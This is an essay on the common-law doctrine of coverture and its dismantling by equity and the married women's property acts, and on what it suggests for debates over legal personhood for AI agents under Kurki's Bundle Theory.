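# Coverture as a Precedent in the Debate over Legal Personhood for AI

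## What marriage did to a woman's legal capacity under coverture

A legal person is an entity that the law treats as having rights and duties in its own name. Adult humans and companies are legal persons, and lawyers and legislators now disagree about whether an AI system could or should be one. Writers on that question cite coverture, the common-law doctrine that merged most of a wife's legal capacity into her husband's, as evidence that the law grants legal personhood, that an entity can have some parts of it without others, and that lawmakers can change it.

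Coverture applied in England and in the American colonies and states until courts of equity and nineteenth-century statutes dismantled it. Lawyers called a married woman a *feme covert*, law French for a "covered" woman. An unmarried or widowed woman was a *feme sole*, who could own property, make contracts and sue in her own name. A woman lost these powers when she married and regained them if her husband died, though her own competence had not changed.

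The classic statement of coverture is in William Blackstone's *Commentaries on the Laws of England*, whose first book appeared in 1765. Blackstone was the first Vinerian professor of English law at Oxford, and early American treatise writers copied whole sections of his work, though historians doubt that he described practice fairly. He begins from the principle that "the husband and wife are one person in law". The woman's legal existence, he explains, "is suspended during the marriage", or "at least is incorporated and consolidated" into her husband's. Under either explanation her legal existence is not abolished, since it can resume after a suspension or continue within her husband's, as a firm's debts continue after a merger. But the explanations differ, because a suspended person does nothing for the time being, while an incorporated one still acts through somebody else. Blackstone does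 not choose between them, and some of his rules fit neither.

### The rules and Blackstone's reasons for them

The bar on dealings between spouses follows most directly from the idea that husband and wife were one person. A man could not grant his wife anything, because that would have implied that she existed separately. He could not make a covenant with her, because he would only have been promising something to himself. For the same reason, marriage generally voided agreements they had made with each other while single. A husband could still leave his wife property by will, because a will took effect only at his death, which ended the coverture.

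The same idea governed lawsuits. A wife injured in her person or property could sue only with her husband's agreement, and in his name as well as her own. Anyone who sued her had to make him a defendant too. Blackstone allows one exception, for a wife whose husband had abjured the realm (sworn to leave the country) or been banished. The husband was then "dead in law", and she could sue and be sued as a feme sole. Blackstone reasons that she would otherwise have had no remedy and no defence.

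The husband took on liabilities in return. He owed the debts his wife brought into the marriage, because "he has adopted her and her circumstances together", but this liability ended if she died before him. He also had to provide her with necessaries, the goods she needed to live. If she bought goods on credit, the seller could collect from him only for necessaries, and not even for those if she had left him for another man and the seller was sufficiently aware of it. The purchases he had to cover depended partly on class. Linda Kerber's *No Constitutional Right to Be Ladies* quotes the American jurist Tapping Reeve, who wrote in his 1816 treatise that a husband was liable for what women of his wife's rank usually bought, but not for "a ship or yoke of oxen".

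Spouses could not testify for or against each other. Blackstone's main reason was again that they were one person, and a lesser one was that neither could be impartial. A wife who testified for her husband would break the maxim that nobody may be a witness in his own cause, and one who testified against him would break the maxim that nobody need accuse himself. Courts usually lifted the bar when the husband's offence was against the wife's own person. A statute of Henry VII also let a woman testify against a man who had carried her off and married her by force. Blackstone did not think she could properly count as his wife, because she had not consented.

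Although Blackstone treats husband and wife as one person, he writes later in the chapter that in some matters the wife is "separately considered; as inferior to him, and acting by his compulsion". He therefore treats deeds she made during the marriage as void, or at least voidable, meaning that a court could later set them aside. The main exception was the *fine*, a transfer of land through a recorded court proceeding, which required a judge to question her alone first to learn whether she was willing. Except in special circumstances, she also could not leave land to her husband by will, because the law presumed that he was coercing her when she made it. His will in her favour, however, was valid. The idea that they were one person cannot explain this difference, since both wills take effect at death. The presumption of coercion can explain it, but is hard to reconcile with the idea that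 they were one person, because a husband can compel his wife only if she exists apart from him.

Because a husband had to answer for his wife's misbehaviour, the older law let him restrain her by physical punishment, or "moderate correction", within the limits that applied to servants and children. Blackstone reports that lawyers began to doubt this power in the reign of Charles II, and that by his own time either spouse could obtain security of the peace against the other. He adds that "the lower rank of people" still claimed the old privilege, and that courts still permitted a husband to confine his wife for gross misbehaviour.

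Blackstone sets out the property rules in the second book of his *Commentaries* (1766), where he returns to the idea that husband and wife are one person. A wife's money and movable goods became her husband's outright. He gained only the rents and profits from her land during the marriage. Her leases and the debts owed to her became fully his only if he took possession of them or did something equivalent. Wealthier families could avoid some of this by having a court of equity protect a wife's separate estate. Blackstone thought that most of a wife's legal disabilities were "intended for her protection and benefit", a claim that is more plausible for the rule on necessaries than for the rule on her savings.

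### What a wife kept

A married woman remained subject to the criminal law. Prosecutors could indict her, and courts could punish her, separately from her husband, because "the union is only a civil union". She was excused for some felonies and lesser crimes if her husband had constrained her, but never for treason or murder. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court stated this excuse broadly in *Commonwealth v. Neal* (1813), under which a husband's presence alone cleared his wife of guilt for many offences. The court made exceptions for crimes against the law of nature and for offences in which the wife was presumably the principal agent. Reeve gave keeping a brothel as an example of the latter.

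A wife could also act as her husband's attorney, meaning his authorised agent. Blackstone thought this was consistent with the idea that husband and wife were one person, because an agent represents her principal and does not separate from him. Since a woman whose own deeds were void could transact legal business for her husband, the common lawyers cannot have thought that marriage made her incompetent.

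A married woman had standing of her own in the church courts. Those courts followed the civil law, descended from Roman law, which treated husband and wife as two persons with separate estates, contracts, debts and injuries. She could therefore sue without her husband in one English court while another would not hear her alone. This is an obvious example for Visa Kurki's Bundle Theory, which holds that legal personhood is a cluster of separable rights, powers and liabilities.

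Widowhood restored the rest of a woman's legal capacity and could even leave her freer than she had been before she married. Under the marriage statute of George II's reign, a bride under twenty-one who married by licence needed the consent of a parent or guardian. Widows were exempt because the law presumed them emancipated.

### One marriage, step by step

An invented example shows how the rules worked together. On the morning of her wedding to Thomas, Mary has £100 in coin, a shop lease worth £200, and a freehold farm that brings in £40 a year. A neighbour owes her £50, and she owes a draper £30.

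The £100 belongs to Thomas as soon as they marry. Chief Justice Appleton says in *Jordan v. Jordan* that a wife's money and goods vest in the husband "immediately and absolutely", and that when he dies they go to his representatives rather than back to her.

Thomas has weaker rights over the lease and the neighbour's debt. He may sell the lease and keep the £200, or collect the £50, but until he does so Mary may still get them back. An opinion on the estate of Miles Riley, reprinted in *Real and Personal Property*, applies this rule to leasehold premises. Whatever the husband had not sold, or dealt with in some equivalent way, went to his widow. The New York decision in *Ryder v. Hulse* (1862) reaches the same position on a legacy due to a wife. The husband's right to collect it was his property, which even the legislature could not take away, but the right ended if he died before her without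 using it.

The farm remains Mary's, although she gets little from it for now. In *Southard v. Plummer*, Justice Wells describes the husband's interest in his wife's land as a freehold estate, with use and control of the land, so Thomas takes the £40 a year. He cannot sell or mortgage the farm on his own, as *Women under the Traditional System of Coverture* explains. Mary cannot sell it on her own either, but the two can convey it together by a fine after a judge has questioned her in private.

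The draper's £30 is now Thomas's to pay. If the draper sues, he sues both of them. Suppose that Thomas pays.

Mary then buys £2 worth of bread and a £60 carriage on credit. Thomas owes the baker, but he owes the coachmaker only if wives of Mary's rank usually bought carriages. The coachmaker cannot enforce the bargain against Mary, because she cannot bind herself by contract. According to Kerber, Reeve explained this rule by the husband's interest much more than the wife's protection. If a wife could bind herself, a creditor could have her imprisoned for debt, and her husband would lose her company.

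If the sale is valid, the carriage belongs to Thomas under the rule in *Coombs v. Read*, where a Massachusetts court held that a cow bought by a wife became her husband's absolute property at common law. It is less clear whether he could keep the carriage and still refuse to pay, so a careful coachmaker would have consulted him before selling it.

Next, a careless driver injures Mary in the street. At common law she can sue only if Thomas agrees, and only in both their names. If they win £25 and the driver pays, the money presumably becomes Thomas's, as her £100 did.

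Then she steals a silver spoon. If she is alone, the prosecutor can indict her and the court will punish her, not Thomas. If he is with her and takes part, the court will probably punish only him. A few years before *Neal*, a judge of the same court had used theft as his standard example of an offence for which a wife was not punishable when she joined her husband in it, although the exception in *Neal* for crimes against the law of nature might seem to cover theft.

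When Thomas dies, Mary is a feme sole again and can own, contract and sue alone. She has the farm and all its rent. She also has dower, the use for life of a third of the land Thomas owned. She does not recover the £100 unless he left it to her in his will. If he neither sold the lease nor collected the neighbour's debt, she has both, worth £250 less whatever the lease has lost as its years ran down. If he did both, which he could do without her consent, she has nothing from either. She might be worse off still if his creditors pursued him during the marriage, because a wife could usually keep only two dresses, her cooking utensils and a bed.

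### Martin v. Commonwealth

The law could excuse a wife who stole in her husband's presence, and that excuse also applied well beyond theft. In *Martin v. Commonwealth* (1805), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court used it to decide who owned an inheritance.

Anna Gordon Martin was the daughter of a rich Boston merchant and the wife of William Martin, a British artillery officer. She inherited a third of her father's estate. By Kerber's account, her share included at least 844 acres, a farm in Braintree and a house on Boston Harbor with its own wharf. The Martins fled with the British in 1776. A 1779 act forfeited the estate of any "inhabitant and member" of Massachusetts who had joined the enemy or withdrawn without permission into territory under British authority. In 1781 a lower court declared the Martins' land forfeit after nobody appeared to defend it, and the state sold it to five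 buyers. Twenty years later their son James asked the state's highest court to reverse that judgment.

Through William's disloyalty, the family could lose only what he owned, an interest in the land for his lifetime. Anna owned the rest, so her son James had to show that she had not forfeited her share by leaving. If her father had left her cash instead of land, it would have become William's as soon as she received it, and James would have had little to claim.

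His lawyers argued that she had not been capable of it. George Blake told the court that a feme covert "has no political relation to the state any more than an alien". Theophilus Parsons argued that the act reached only people who had freely renounced their allegiance, and that wives, like infants and the insane, had no will in law and so could not. For the state, Attorney General James Sullivan asked, "Cannot a feme-covert levy war and conspire to levy war?" and pointed out that a wife could commit treason. He added that if the act's masculine pronouns left women out, then the state constitution secured them no rights. His colleague Daniel Davis relied on a section that gave a wife who stayed behind the income from a third of her husband's estate. He argued that legislators who rewarded wives for staying must have believed that wives could choose.

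The judges reversed the forfeiture. Theodore Sedgwick compared Anna's departure to a theft that a wife committed with her husband, for which the law did not punish her. He reasoned that Anna had not withdrawn from Massachusetts but was, "if I may so express it, withdrawn by him". Simeon Strong argued from property law that Anna could not have sold this land during the marriage, and William could not have sold it so as to bind her, so neither of them could forfeit her share. Chief Justice Francis Dana agreed that wives, "having no will, could not incur the forfeiture", and also found a procedural error. George Thacher voted to reverse on that error alone and gave no opinion about wives. Samuel Sewall was absent, but Dana reported that Sewall shared the majority's view of the statute.

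Sedgwick's answer to Davis is the weakest part of his opinion. He correctly observed that the section on wives who stayed dealt with their husbands' property, not their own, but this does not refute the point that a wife who was free to stay had a choice. The ruling is also narrower than some of its language suggests. The court was interpreting a single statute, and Sedgwick took care to say that people who had sided with the king from the start could not be punished as traitors. If Anna's departure had been treason, coercion would not have excused it.

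Within those limits, the case shows how closely coverture tied responsibility to capacity. The judges would not hold Anna Martin responsible for a decision they thought a wife could not make. The state's lawyers, who were trying to keep her land, insisted that she could make it, while her son's claim depended on her having had no will of her own. Kerber notes the irony that the family saved the property by denying that she was an autonomous citizen with civic responsibilities.

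## How equity courts and statutes reduced and ended coverture

Anna Martin's son could recover her inheritance partly because it was land. A father who wanted to leave money or shares to a married daughter needed another way to keep them from her husband. He could use a trust, in which one person owns property but must use it for somebody else's benefit. Courts of equity, chief among them the English Court of Chancery, enforced these arrangements. The father transferred the property to trustees for his daughter's "sole and separate use". At common law the trustees owned it, so her husband acquired nothing. In Chancery she could make the trustees pay her the income. Lawyers called this property her separate estate.

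A trust could not stop a husband from talking his wife into selling the property and giving him the money. Many settlements therefore contained a restraint on anticipation, a clause that prevented her from selling the property or drawing on its income before it fell due. The clause protected her by removing a power that an unmarried owner had. Trusts were also of little use to families with no property to put in them. Khan (1996) writes in *Married Women's Property Laws and Female Commercial Activity* that equity helped only a small class of people, mainly the daughters of wealthy parents.

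Despite the common law, customs in London and other English cities let a married woman run a business as a feme sole. Tait's *Feme Sole Traders* gives the example of Susanna Passavant, who opened a luxury shop called The Plume of Feathers in the early 1750s, kept it after she married, and supplied George and Martha Washington. To get this status, a wife registered in a local court. Her business had to be separate from her husband's, and if he took part in hers, an opponent could challenge her status.

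Lenders could sue a registered trader without also suing her husband, and they could not reach his assets if her business failed. Tait therefore argues that the law tolerated the exception because it served creditors and husbands. A South Carolina statute of 1744, which Khan quotes, supports this argument. Some married traders had borrowed money and then pleaded coverture when their lenders sued. The colony responded by allowing married sole traders to sue and making them liable to be sued.

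### The dispute over Blackstone

Historians disagree about how much these exceptions mattered. In *Woman as a Force in History*, Mary Beard (1946) argues that American lawyers and feminists mistook Blackstone's chapter for the whole law. Law students liked the *Commentaries* because the book was compact and readable, and many of them neglected equity. Leaders of the women's movement, who had no access to legal training in American colleges, repeated this account. Elizabeth Cady Stanton told New York's legislature in 1854 that a bride met "instant civil death". Beard objects that by then nearly every state recognised equity in some measure, and that the treatises of James Kent and Joseph Story explained at length how it could protect a wife's property.

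Beard shows that the law offered wives an escape from coverture, but her evidence comes from treatises and speeches, which cannot show how many wives used it. McDevitt and Irwin (2017), in *The Narrowing of the Gender Wealth Gap across the Nineteenth-Century United States*, note that historians still need more evidence on how far separate estates affected women's wealth. Beard is also a little unfair to the feminists, who did not all defer to Blackstone. In 1852, Matilda Joslyn Gage noticed that he was inconsistent about whether husband and wife were one person, and argued that one half of a person cannot protect or direct the other half.

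The historian Laura Edwards argues that Blackstone's synthesis narrowed the powers of wives, and that American states then adopted it. If so, Blackstone misdescribed the law of 1765 but came closer to describing American law in 1840, and Stanton was attacking rules that courts applied. Some of Beard's own evidence fits this account. In 1776 Edmund Pendleton proposed basing Virginia's revised laws on the *Commentaries*, and lost by one vote. By the 1820s, Beard writes, lawyers had imposed the outlines of Blackstone's chapter on large parts of the country. Wives' legal capacity may therefore have shrunk before the statutes enlarged it. "Coverture and Dignity", a comment in the journal *Law and Social Inquiry*, warns against taking the metaphor of merger literally, and Blackstone's many exceptions support that warning.

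### The American statutes

American legislatures began by reforming wives' ownership of property. Mississippi's act of 1839, one of the earliest, let a wife own property in her own name and protected it from her husband's creditors. Khan describes the act as merely protecting white wives' holdings of enslaved people from seizure. The husband still managed his wife's property, and neither spouse could sell it without the other's consent.

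*New York’s Married Women’s Property Act, 1848* went further by letting a wife keep what she owned when she married, and anything she later received by gift or will, "as if she were a single female". Her husband could not dispose of this property, and his creditors could not take it, except that they could still take the property of women who were already married to pay debts their husbands had run up before the act. The legislature excluded gifts from the husband, presumably so that a debtor could not hide his assets by giving them to his wife.

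The 1848 act did not cover wages, so a husband could still take the pay of a wife who owned a house. New York's legislature passed an earnings act in 1860. In 1862 it repealed other provisions that had given married mothers a right to guardianship of their children and widows a right to manage their late husbands' estates.

Other states acted at very different times. Massachusetts gave wives the power to own and sell property, control their earnings, sue and make wills in a single act of 1855. Virginia's legislature debated a bill in 1849 but passed no act until 1877. In 1887, a third of the states still had no statute protecting a wife's control of her earnings.

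Judges often read the new statutes narrowly. In *Cole v. Van Riper*, which Khan quotes, an Illinois court thought that a wife could not control her property as a single woman did "without practically leaving her at liberty to annul the marriage". Courts also refused to let spouses sue each other for torts, which are civil wrongs such as assault. Some courts relaxed this rule between 1914 and 1920, but most of them returned to it over the next two decades, possibly because they feared couples would collude to defraud car insurers.

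### England in 1870 and 1882

Parliament's first general statute, *33 & 34 Victoria c.93*, usually called the Married Women's Property Act 1870, let a wife keep what she earned in a job or in a trade separate from her husband's, and sue for it in her own name. Women who married after the Act also kept personal property inherited from a relative who died without a will, the rents of land inherited in the same way, and sums of up to £200 under a deed or will. Oddly, a married daughter could therefore keep £1,000 if her father died without a will, but the same sum left to her by will went to her husband unless her father had put it in trust.

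Mary, the bride in the earlier example, would have gained little by marrying Thomas in 1871. Unless he agreed otherwise in writing, he would still have taken her £100 and the rent from her farm, because she owned both before the wedding. But he would no longer have owed the draper £30. The draper could instead have sued Mary and collected from any separate property she had. Parliament corrected this in 1874 by making a husband liable again, up to the value of what he had received through his wife.

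The *Married Women's Property Act 1882* replaced the list of protected items with a general rule. Section 1 let a wife acquire, hold and dispose of any property as her separate property, as an unmarried woman (a feme sole) could, "without the intervention of any trustee". Equity had developed separate property for wealthy families, and Parliament now extended it to every woman who married after the Act. Women who were already married had it only for property that came to them after the Act.

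Section 1 also let a wife make contracts, and sue or be sued without her husband. Her contracts bound only her separate property, whereas an unmarried woman was personally liable for hers. A court presumed that a wife intended any contract to bind her separate property unless somebody proved otherwise. The contract then bound the separate property she had at the time and any she acquired later. If she lost a lawsuit, the damages and costs came out of that property "and not otherwise". She could become bankrupt only if she carried on a trade separately from her husband, and even then only in respect of her separate property.

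If Mary had married in 1883, she would have kept her £100, her lease, her farm and its rent, and the £50 her neighbour owed her. The draper could have sued her alone, and so could the coachmaker who sold her a £60 carriage. If she had owned only £40 at the time, the coachmaker could have taken that and waited for her to inherit more, but he could not have made her pay in any other way. She could have sued the careless driver without Thomas and kept the £25. The Act did not change the excuse for a wife who stole in her husband's company, so the silver spoon case would have had the same result.

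### What the 1882 Act left in place

Hayward (2017) writes in *Married Women's Property Act 1882* that the 1882 Act removed "many (though not all)" of coverture's disadvantages. Section 12 let a wife sue her husband to protect her separate property but otherwise barred spouses from suing each other for torts. Mary could have sued Thomas for smashing her furniture, but not for breaking her arm. She also could not prosecute him over her property while they lived together. Under section 3, if she lent him money for his business and he went bankrupt, she could be repaid only after his other creditors.

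Section 19 preserved restraints on anticipation. If Mary's father had left her the farm under such a clause, the coachmaker could not have forced its sale or claimed rent that was not yet due, and Mary could not have sold it herself. Under the Act, however, a restraint that a woman placed on her own property did not protect it from debts she had contracted before marriage.

Parliament removed these remnants over the next eighty years. The Law Reform (Married Women and Tortfeasors) Act 1935 abolished the special category of separate property. A wife could now own property, make contracts, incur debts and go bankrupt as an unmarried woman could, and her liability became personal. The same Act ended a husband's liability for his wife's torts and barred new restraints on anticipation. The Married Women (Restraint upon Anticipation) Act 1949 abolished the existing ones. The Law Reform (Husband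 and Wife) Act 1962 let spouses sue each other in tort, although a court could halt a case that would not substantially benefit either of them. The Married Women's Property Act 1882 no longer contains sections 1 to 5, because a special rule that a wife can own property is no longer needed.

### United States v. Yazell

Some remnants of coverture in America lasted just as long. Delbert Yazell ran a children's clothing shop, Yazell's Little Ages, in Lampasas, Texas, with occasional help from his wife, Ethel Mae. After a flood ruined the shop's stock in May 1957, the Small Business Administration, a federal agency, lent the couple $12,000, and both signed the note. For the mortgage on the shop's goods, a notary questioned Ethel Mae apart from her husband and certified that she had signed willingly, much as a judge had questioned wives before a fine in Blackstone's time.

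The Yazells could not repay the loan. The government foreclosed on the goods and sued for the balance of about $4,000. Ethel Mae replied that she was married. Under the Texas law of the time, a wife could not bind her separate property by a contract of this kind unless a court had first removed her legal disability, and she had never obtained such an order.

The U.S. Supreme Court sided with Yazell by 6–3 in *United States v. Yazell* (1966). Justice Abe Fortas called coverture "peculiar and obsolete", but wrote that the agency had known Texas law when it negotiated the loan. He concluded that its interest in collecting the money did not justify overriding a state's rules on family property. Justice Hugo Black dissented, joined by two colleagues. He objected that the old fiction had always meant that "though the husband and wife are one, the one is the husband", and that a woman who could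 borrow money could pay it back.

As in *Martin v. Commonwealth*, a wife kept her property because the law denied her a legal capacity that the government wanted her to have. Texas repealed its rule in 1963, too late to affect the loan. Michigan still had a modified form of coverture. The government listed ten more states that limited married women's contracts to some degree, though the Court noted that none of those limits would have applied to facts like the Yazells'.

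### Why legislatures acted

Concern about debt, more than belief in wives' independence, motivated the earliest American acts. Khan traces them to the downturn of the late 1830s, when legislators wanted to protect some family property from husbands' creditors. Fathers had a related interest in preventing reckless sons-in-law from losing gifts made to daughters.

Protecting a wife's property without giving her control of it allowed families to use her ownership to cheat lenders. Khan searched American cases involving married women and found that 40 percent of those before 1830 concerned fraud and creditors. Honest dealings were difficult too. The court in *Small v. Small* complained that a tradesman who contracted with a wife needed "a knowledge of the most intricate questions of law". Khan argues that legislatures resolved the uncertainty by letting wives control their property and holding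 them liable for their own contracts. On this account, creditors' interests help explain both the limits of the first acts and the wider powers that followed.

Women also campaigned for reform. Ernestine Rose began pressing for a New York statute in 1836, and Paulina Wright Davis and Stanton later joined her. But the organised women's rights movement cannot explain the earliest laws, because its first convention, at Seneca Falls, met three months after New York passed its 1848 act. Opponents did take the threat to husbands seriously. In 1868, *The Times* of London asked what would prevent a wife with her own property and earnings "from going where she likes".

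Men alone elected the legislators who passed these laws. The economists Doepke and Tertilt (2009), in *Women's Liberation*, built a model to explain why men would give up power over their wives. In the model, mothers care more about their children's welfare than fathers do, so children get more schooling when wives have a say. A man would prefer his own wife to have no rights, but he gains when other men's wives have them, because his daughters get better treatment from their husbands and his children find better-educated people to marry. Since the law applies to every wife, he has to weigh his loss against these gains. He votes for reform once the return to education passes a threshold.

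Doepke and Tertilt also considered whether demand for women's labour could have produced the same result. In their model, output is Y = A(l_f)^α(l_m)^(1−α), where l_f and l_m are the effective labour of women and men, and they raised α to make women's work more valuable. This gave women in the model more education, higher relative wages and fewer children. But the average education of boys and girls together did not change, so men had no new reason to vote for reform. In any case, under 5 percent of married women in the United States did paid work, even at the end of the century.

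The historical timing fits the model. American women had almost seven children on average in 1800 and about 3.5 in 1900. Primary school enrolment rose from under half of children in 1840 to nearly all by 1880. Among articles in *The Times* that mentioned women's rights, the share also mentioning education rose from 23 percent in 1840–1869 to 41 percent in 1870–1899, though Doepke and Tertilt warn that an article could contain both terms without connecting them. Many other things changed in the same decades, so none of this shows that schooling caused the reforms.

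The theory also fits the later acts better than the first ones. Doepke and Tertilt date the first American property act to Maine in 1844, which omits Mississippi's earlier act, under which husbands gave up hardly any power.

### What changed for wives

Carole Shammas argued in 1994 that the acts greatly increased women's wealth. McDevitt and Irwin summarise the evidence, which comes from probate records (court files on dead people's estates). Just before the American Revolution, women accounted for less than a tenth of the estates courts inventoried and less than a twentieth of the wealth in them. By the end of the nineteenth century, they accounted for more than a third of the estates and perhaps a quarter of the wealth.

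McDevitt and Irwin found that much of the increase came too early for the married women's property acts to explain it. In Henrico County, Virginia, which includes Richmond, women's share of inventoried wealth rose from 1.3 percent in 1750–1775 to 18 percent in 1850–1860, well before the state's 1877 act. In Baltimore, women wrote 9 percent of wills in 1800 and 40 percent in 1840, two years before Maryland's first act. The acts were also not retroactive, and Shammas herself expected their main effect on probate records to take thirty or forty years. The trend was uneven, however, and in rural Essex County, Virginia, women's share of wealth was only 6 percent in the 1850s.

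These figures are weaker evidence about coverture than they seem, because most of the women were unmarried or widowed and could already legally own property. McDevitt and Irwin sampled 40 women's inventories from Henrico in the 1850s and could identify only three of the women as wives. In Fredericksburg, Virginia, they found at most two wills by wives in any decade before 1900, then nine in the 1910s and ten in the 1920s. The increase came about when an effect of the 1877 act should appear, though the numbers are small.

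Khan used patents to look for a faster response to the reforms. A wife who could not own her invention, license it or sue an infringer had less reason to patent it. Khan collected 4,198 patents granted to women between 1790 and 1895 and compared patents per woman across states and years, controlling for time trends and regional differences. Women's patenting rose sharply in states that reformed their laws and was lowest in states that did not. The effect was stronger in cities. States did not adopt reforms at random, so commercial growth may explain part of the pattern, but one would expect this result if wives had previously held back because their husbands would control the proceeds.

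In England, the 1870 Act changed what wives chose to own. Land had been safer for a wife to hold than personal property, since her husband could not sell it without her. In *The Price of Independence*, Combs studied lower-middle-class women who married around the time of the Act and calculated an implicit price for personal property that reflected the risk of losing it to a husband. That price fell by 40 percent for women who married after the Act. McDevitt and Irwin report that Combs also found that wives' holdings shifted markedly from land to personal property, but that their total wealth did not initially increase.

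## Does coverture show that legal personality comes in parts?

An Englishwoman who married in 1883 could own a farm and sue a careless driver, but she could not sue her husband for breaking her arm. One could call her a partial legal person or a full one with fewer rights than her unmarried sister, depending on what legal personality is.

Most lawyers hold that a legal person is anything that holds, or can hold, legal rights or duties, which *Legal Personhood* (Kurki 2023) calls the Orthodox View. Some versions require either a right or a duty, and others require both. A New York court required both in 2014, when it refused to treat a chimpanzee as a legal person because chimpanzees cannot bear duties. A baby would not be a legal person by that test either. Lawyers in continental Europe usually ask whether the legal system treats an entity as a potential holder of rights. The legal philosopher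 Hans Kelsen thought that the legal person is just the set of rights and duties, distinct from the human being.

Kurki objects that the Orthodox View explains gradual change badly, and gives women's progress towards full legal personhood as an example. If one legal duty is enough to make someone a legal person, a feme covert was one in 1765, because she had duties that prosecutors could indict her for breaching. By that test her status was the same in 1883, although Parliament had meanwhile given her control of her wages, her savings and most of her lawsuits.

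A defender of the Orthodox View can fairly reply that wives gained rights, not personality, and that a definition of "employee" is not flawed because it covers both a clerk and a director. Nobody disputes that a wife's capacities came in parts, and coverture cannot settle whether "personality" is the right name for the whole set. But it does show how little anyone learns from the label, since a coachmaker who learned that Mary was a legal person would still not know whether he could sue her.

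Kurki has a stronger argument, which does not depend on the example of wives. Many theorists think that an animal or a human has a right whenever somebody else's duty serves its interests. On that theory, laws against cruelty give animals rights, so the Orthodox View makes animals legal persons, which few lawyers accept. Other theorists think that having a right means controlling somebody else's duty. Babies then have no rights, and *Why Things Can Hold Rights* points out that they would not be legal persons if personality depended on holding rights.

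### The Bundle Theory

Kurki's alternative, the Bundle Theory, models legal personality on ownership. An owner can normally use a thing, sell it and keep other people away from it, but may lack one of these powers and still be the owner. Mary would have owned her farm even if a restraint on anticipation had stopped her from selling it. Similarly, a legal person holds many rights, powers and liabilities, which Kurki calls incidents, but need not hold all of them.

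The passive incidents require no ability to act, so a baby can have them. Four concern the baby's position towards other people and the state: protection of life, liberty and bodily integrity; the capacity to benefit from special rights, such as those under a contract made in the baby's name; the capacity to own property; and immunity from being owned. The other three are standing in court, victim status in criminal law, and the capacity to suffer harm that the law recognises and may compensate. Adults normally also have two active incidents. They can exercise their rights without a representative, for example by signing a contract, and they are legally responsible for what they do.

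According to *Beyond Dualism(s)* (Folková 2024), an earlier version of the theory counted owning property and not being property as a single incident. Coverture is a good reason to separate them, because a woman lost most of her movable property when she married but did not become property herself.

### Four holders compared

The table applies Kurki's nine incidents to three free adult women and an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks for a user with little supervision. The entries for the women follow from the rules in Blackstone and the 1882 Act.

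| Incident | Feme sole, 1765 | Feme covert, 1765 | Wife married in England in 1883 | AI agent today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Passive** | | | | |
| Protection of life, liberty and body | Yes | Partly; her husband could sometimes confine her | Partly; the 1882 Act did not deal with this | No |
| Benefiting from special rights | Yes | Partly; he could collect debts owed to her | Yes | No |
| Owning property | Yes | Partly; land, but not money or goods | Yes | No |
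| Being nobody's property | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Standing in court | Yes | Partly; usually only jointly with him | Mostly; not against him for most torts | No |
| Victim status in criminal law | Yes | Partly; for crimes against her person | Mostly; limited if he took her property | No |
| Suffering harm the law recognises | Yes | Partly; he probably kept the damages | Yes | No |
| **Active** | | | | |
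| Acting without a representative | Yes | Partly; with him, she could sell her land | Mostly; a restraint could stop her selling | No |
| Legal responsibility | Yes | Partly; for crimes, but not for her contracts | Mostly; only her separate property was at risk | No |

Several entries are open to dispute. The list covers private and criminal law but not political rights, so the feme sole has every incident on it even though she could not vote or sit in Parliament. The word "free" is needed because an enslaved woman was property whether or not she was married.

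Nobody owned a wife under coverture, even though her husband could take her savings and lock her up. He could not sell her or leave her to somebody in his will, and his creditors could not take her, though they could take most of her clothes.

The spouses' inability to sue each other could be classed as a lack of either standing or recognised harm. It is classed here under standing because section 12 of the 1882 Act barred the lawsuit. If a stranger had broken Mary's arm, she could have sued him alone and kept the money.

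The AI agent's column is the easiest to fill in, though two entries need defending. AI agents already place orders and make trades, but the user is the one acting in law. *From Slaves to Synths?* (Chesterman, 2026) explains that the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law for American states, makes such transactions valid without making the software a party to them. The user is bound by the transaction, just as a writer is bound by a slip of the pen.

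The other difficulty is a Virginia statute that gives delivery robots on pavements the "rights and responsibilities applicable to a pedestrian". Kurki reads this as shorthand for applying the pedestrian rules to robots, and notes that the same statute gives rights to bicycles. A driver who crushed a delivery robot would presumably have to compensate its owner. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) found that the law treated AI systems as objects wherever it had addressed the question.

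In 1765, a wife had one of the nine incidents of legal personality in full and parts of the other eight, whereas the AI agent has none and somebody owns it.

### Cutting a bundle and building one

Mary had the whole bundle of incidents before she married, and would have it again if Thomas died first. Her case shows that the law can remove some of a person's incidents and leave others, but not that it can give a few to something that has none and is owned by somebody. Writers on AI have long treated these as the same kind of change. *AI as Legal Persons*, by Novelli, Floridi and Sartor, describes two papers from the 1980s in which Willick compared the possible recognition of computers with the earlier recognition of Black people, women and corporations. Willick also suggested a "partial personality" for AI, for specific legal purposes.

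Of the examples on Willick's list, the corporation is the closest precedent for giving AI legal rights and duties, because lawyers chose the corporation's rights and duties from scratch. Medieval monks could not own property, so canon lawyers had to explain how a monastery could. Pope Innocent IV declared monasteries and similar bodies to be fictional persons, which could own assets but which the Church could not excommunicate. A modern company can make contracts and sue, but as Novelli and colleagues point out, it cannot be a spouse or a child, and EU law gives it no data protection rights. The company also shows that a legal person can have owners, which coverture cannot show.

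The precedent is limited, however, because a company acts through its directors and employees, and Chesterman objects that an AI system has no such people inside it. Lawmakers could set up a company to hold assets for an AI system, but Alexander and colleagues argue that the company would then be the legal person and the system would still be an object.

A pet trust comes closer to giving an incident to the thing itself. Some American states let an owner leave money in trust for a dog. Kurki suggests that the dog may then own property while remaining property. But the dog only benefits, and a human trustee does everything else. For an AI agent that is supposed to make contracts, the corporation is still the better comparison.

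### Acting in somebody else's name

Coverture is a better precedent for the more modest proposal that AI systems act only on behalf of humans. Under Blackstone's rule that a wife could act as her husband's attorney, a woman whose own deeds were void could sign for him and bind him. Chesterman lists a similar arrangement, "functional recognition", among four options for governing very advanced AI. In limited fields such as trading, logistics or exploration, the law would let AI systems act for humans but "never in their own name". Humans would remain liable, and courts would be able to trace liability to them.

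Blackstone's rule, which Chesterman does not cite, is a precedent for the main legal idea behind this option, that someone may be able to bind another person without being able to bind herself. Kurki offers three scales for placing an AI system: how far it has assets and debts of its own, how far its acts count as its own, and how far it is responsible for them. Functional recognition puts AI at the bottom of all three. A wife signing for her husband was in much the same position for that one transaction.

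The likeness between a wife and an AI agent weakens when something goes wrong. Suppose Thomas authorises his wife Mary to sell his horse, and she accepts half of what it is worth. The sale binds him, and he cannot recover the loss from her because the common law treats them as one person. A trader whose AI agent makes the same mistake cannot recover anything from the agent either, but might have a claim against the company that built it. If Mary had stolen the buyer's purse during the sale, the buyer could have had her prosecuted, whereas nobody can prosecute an AI agent.

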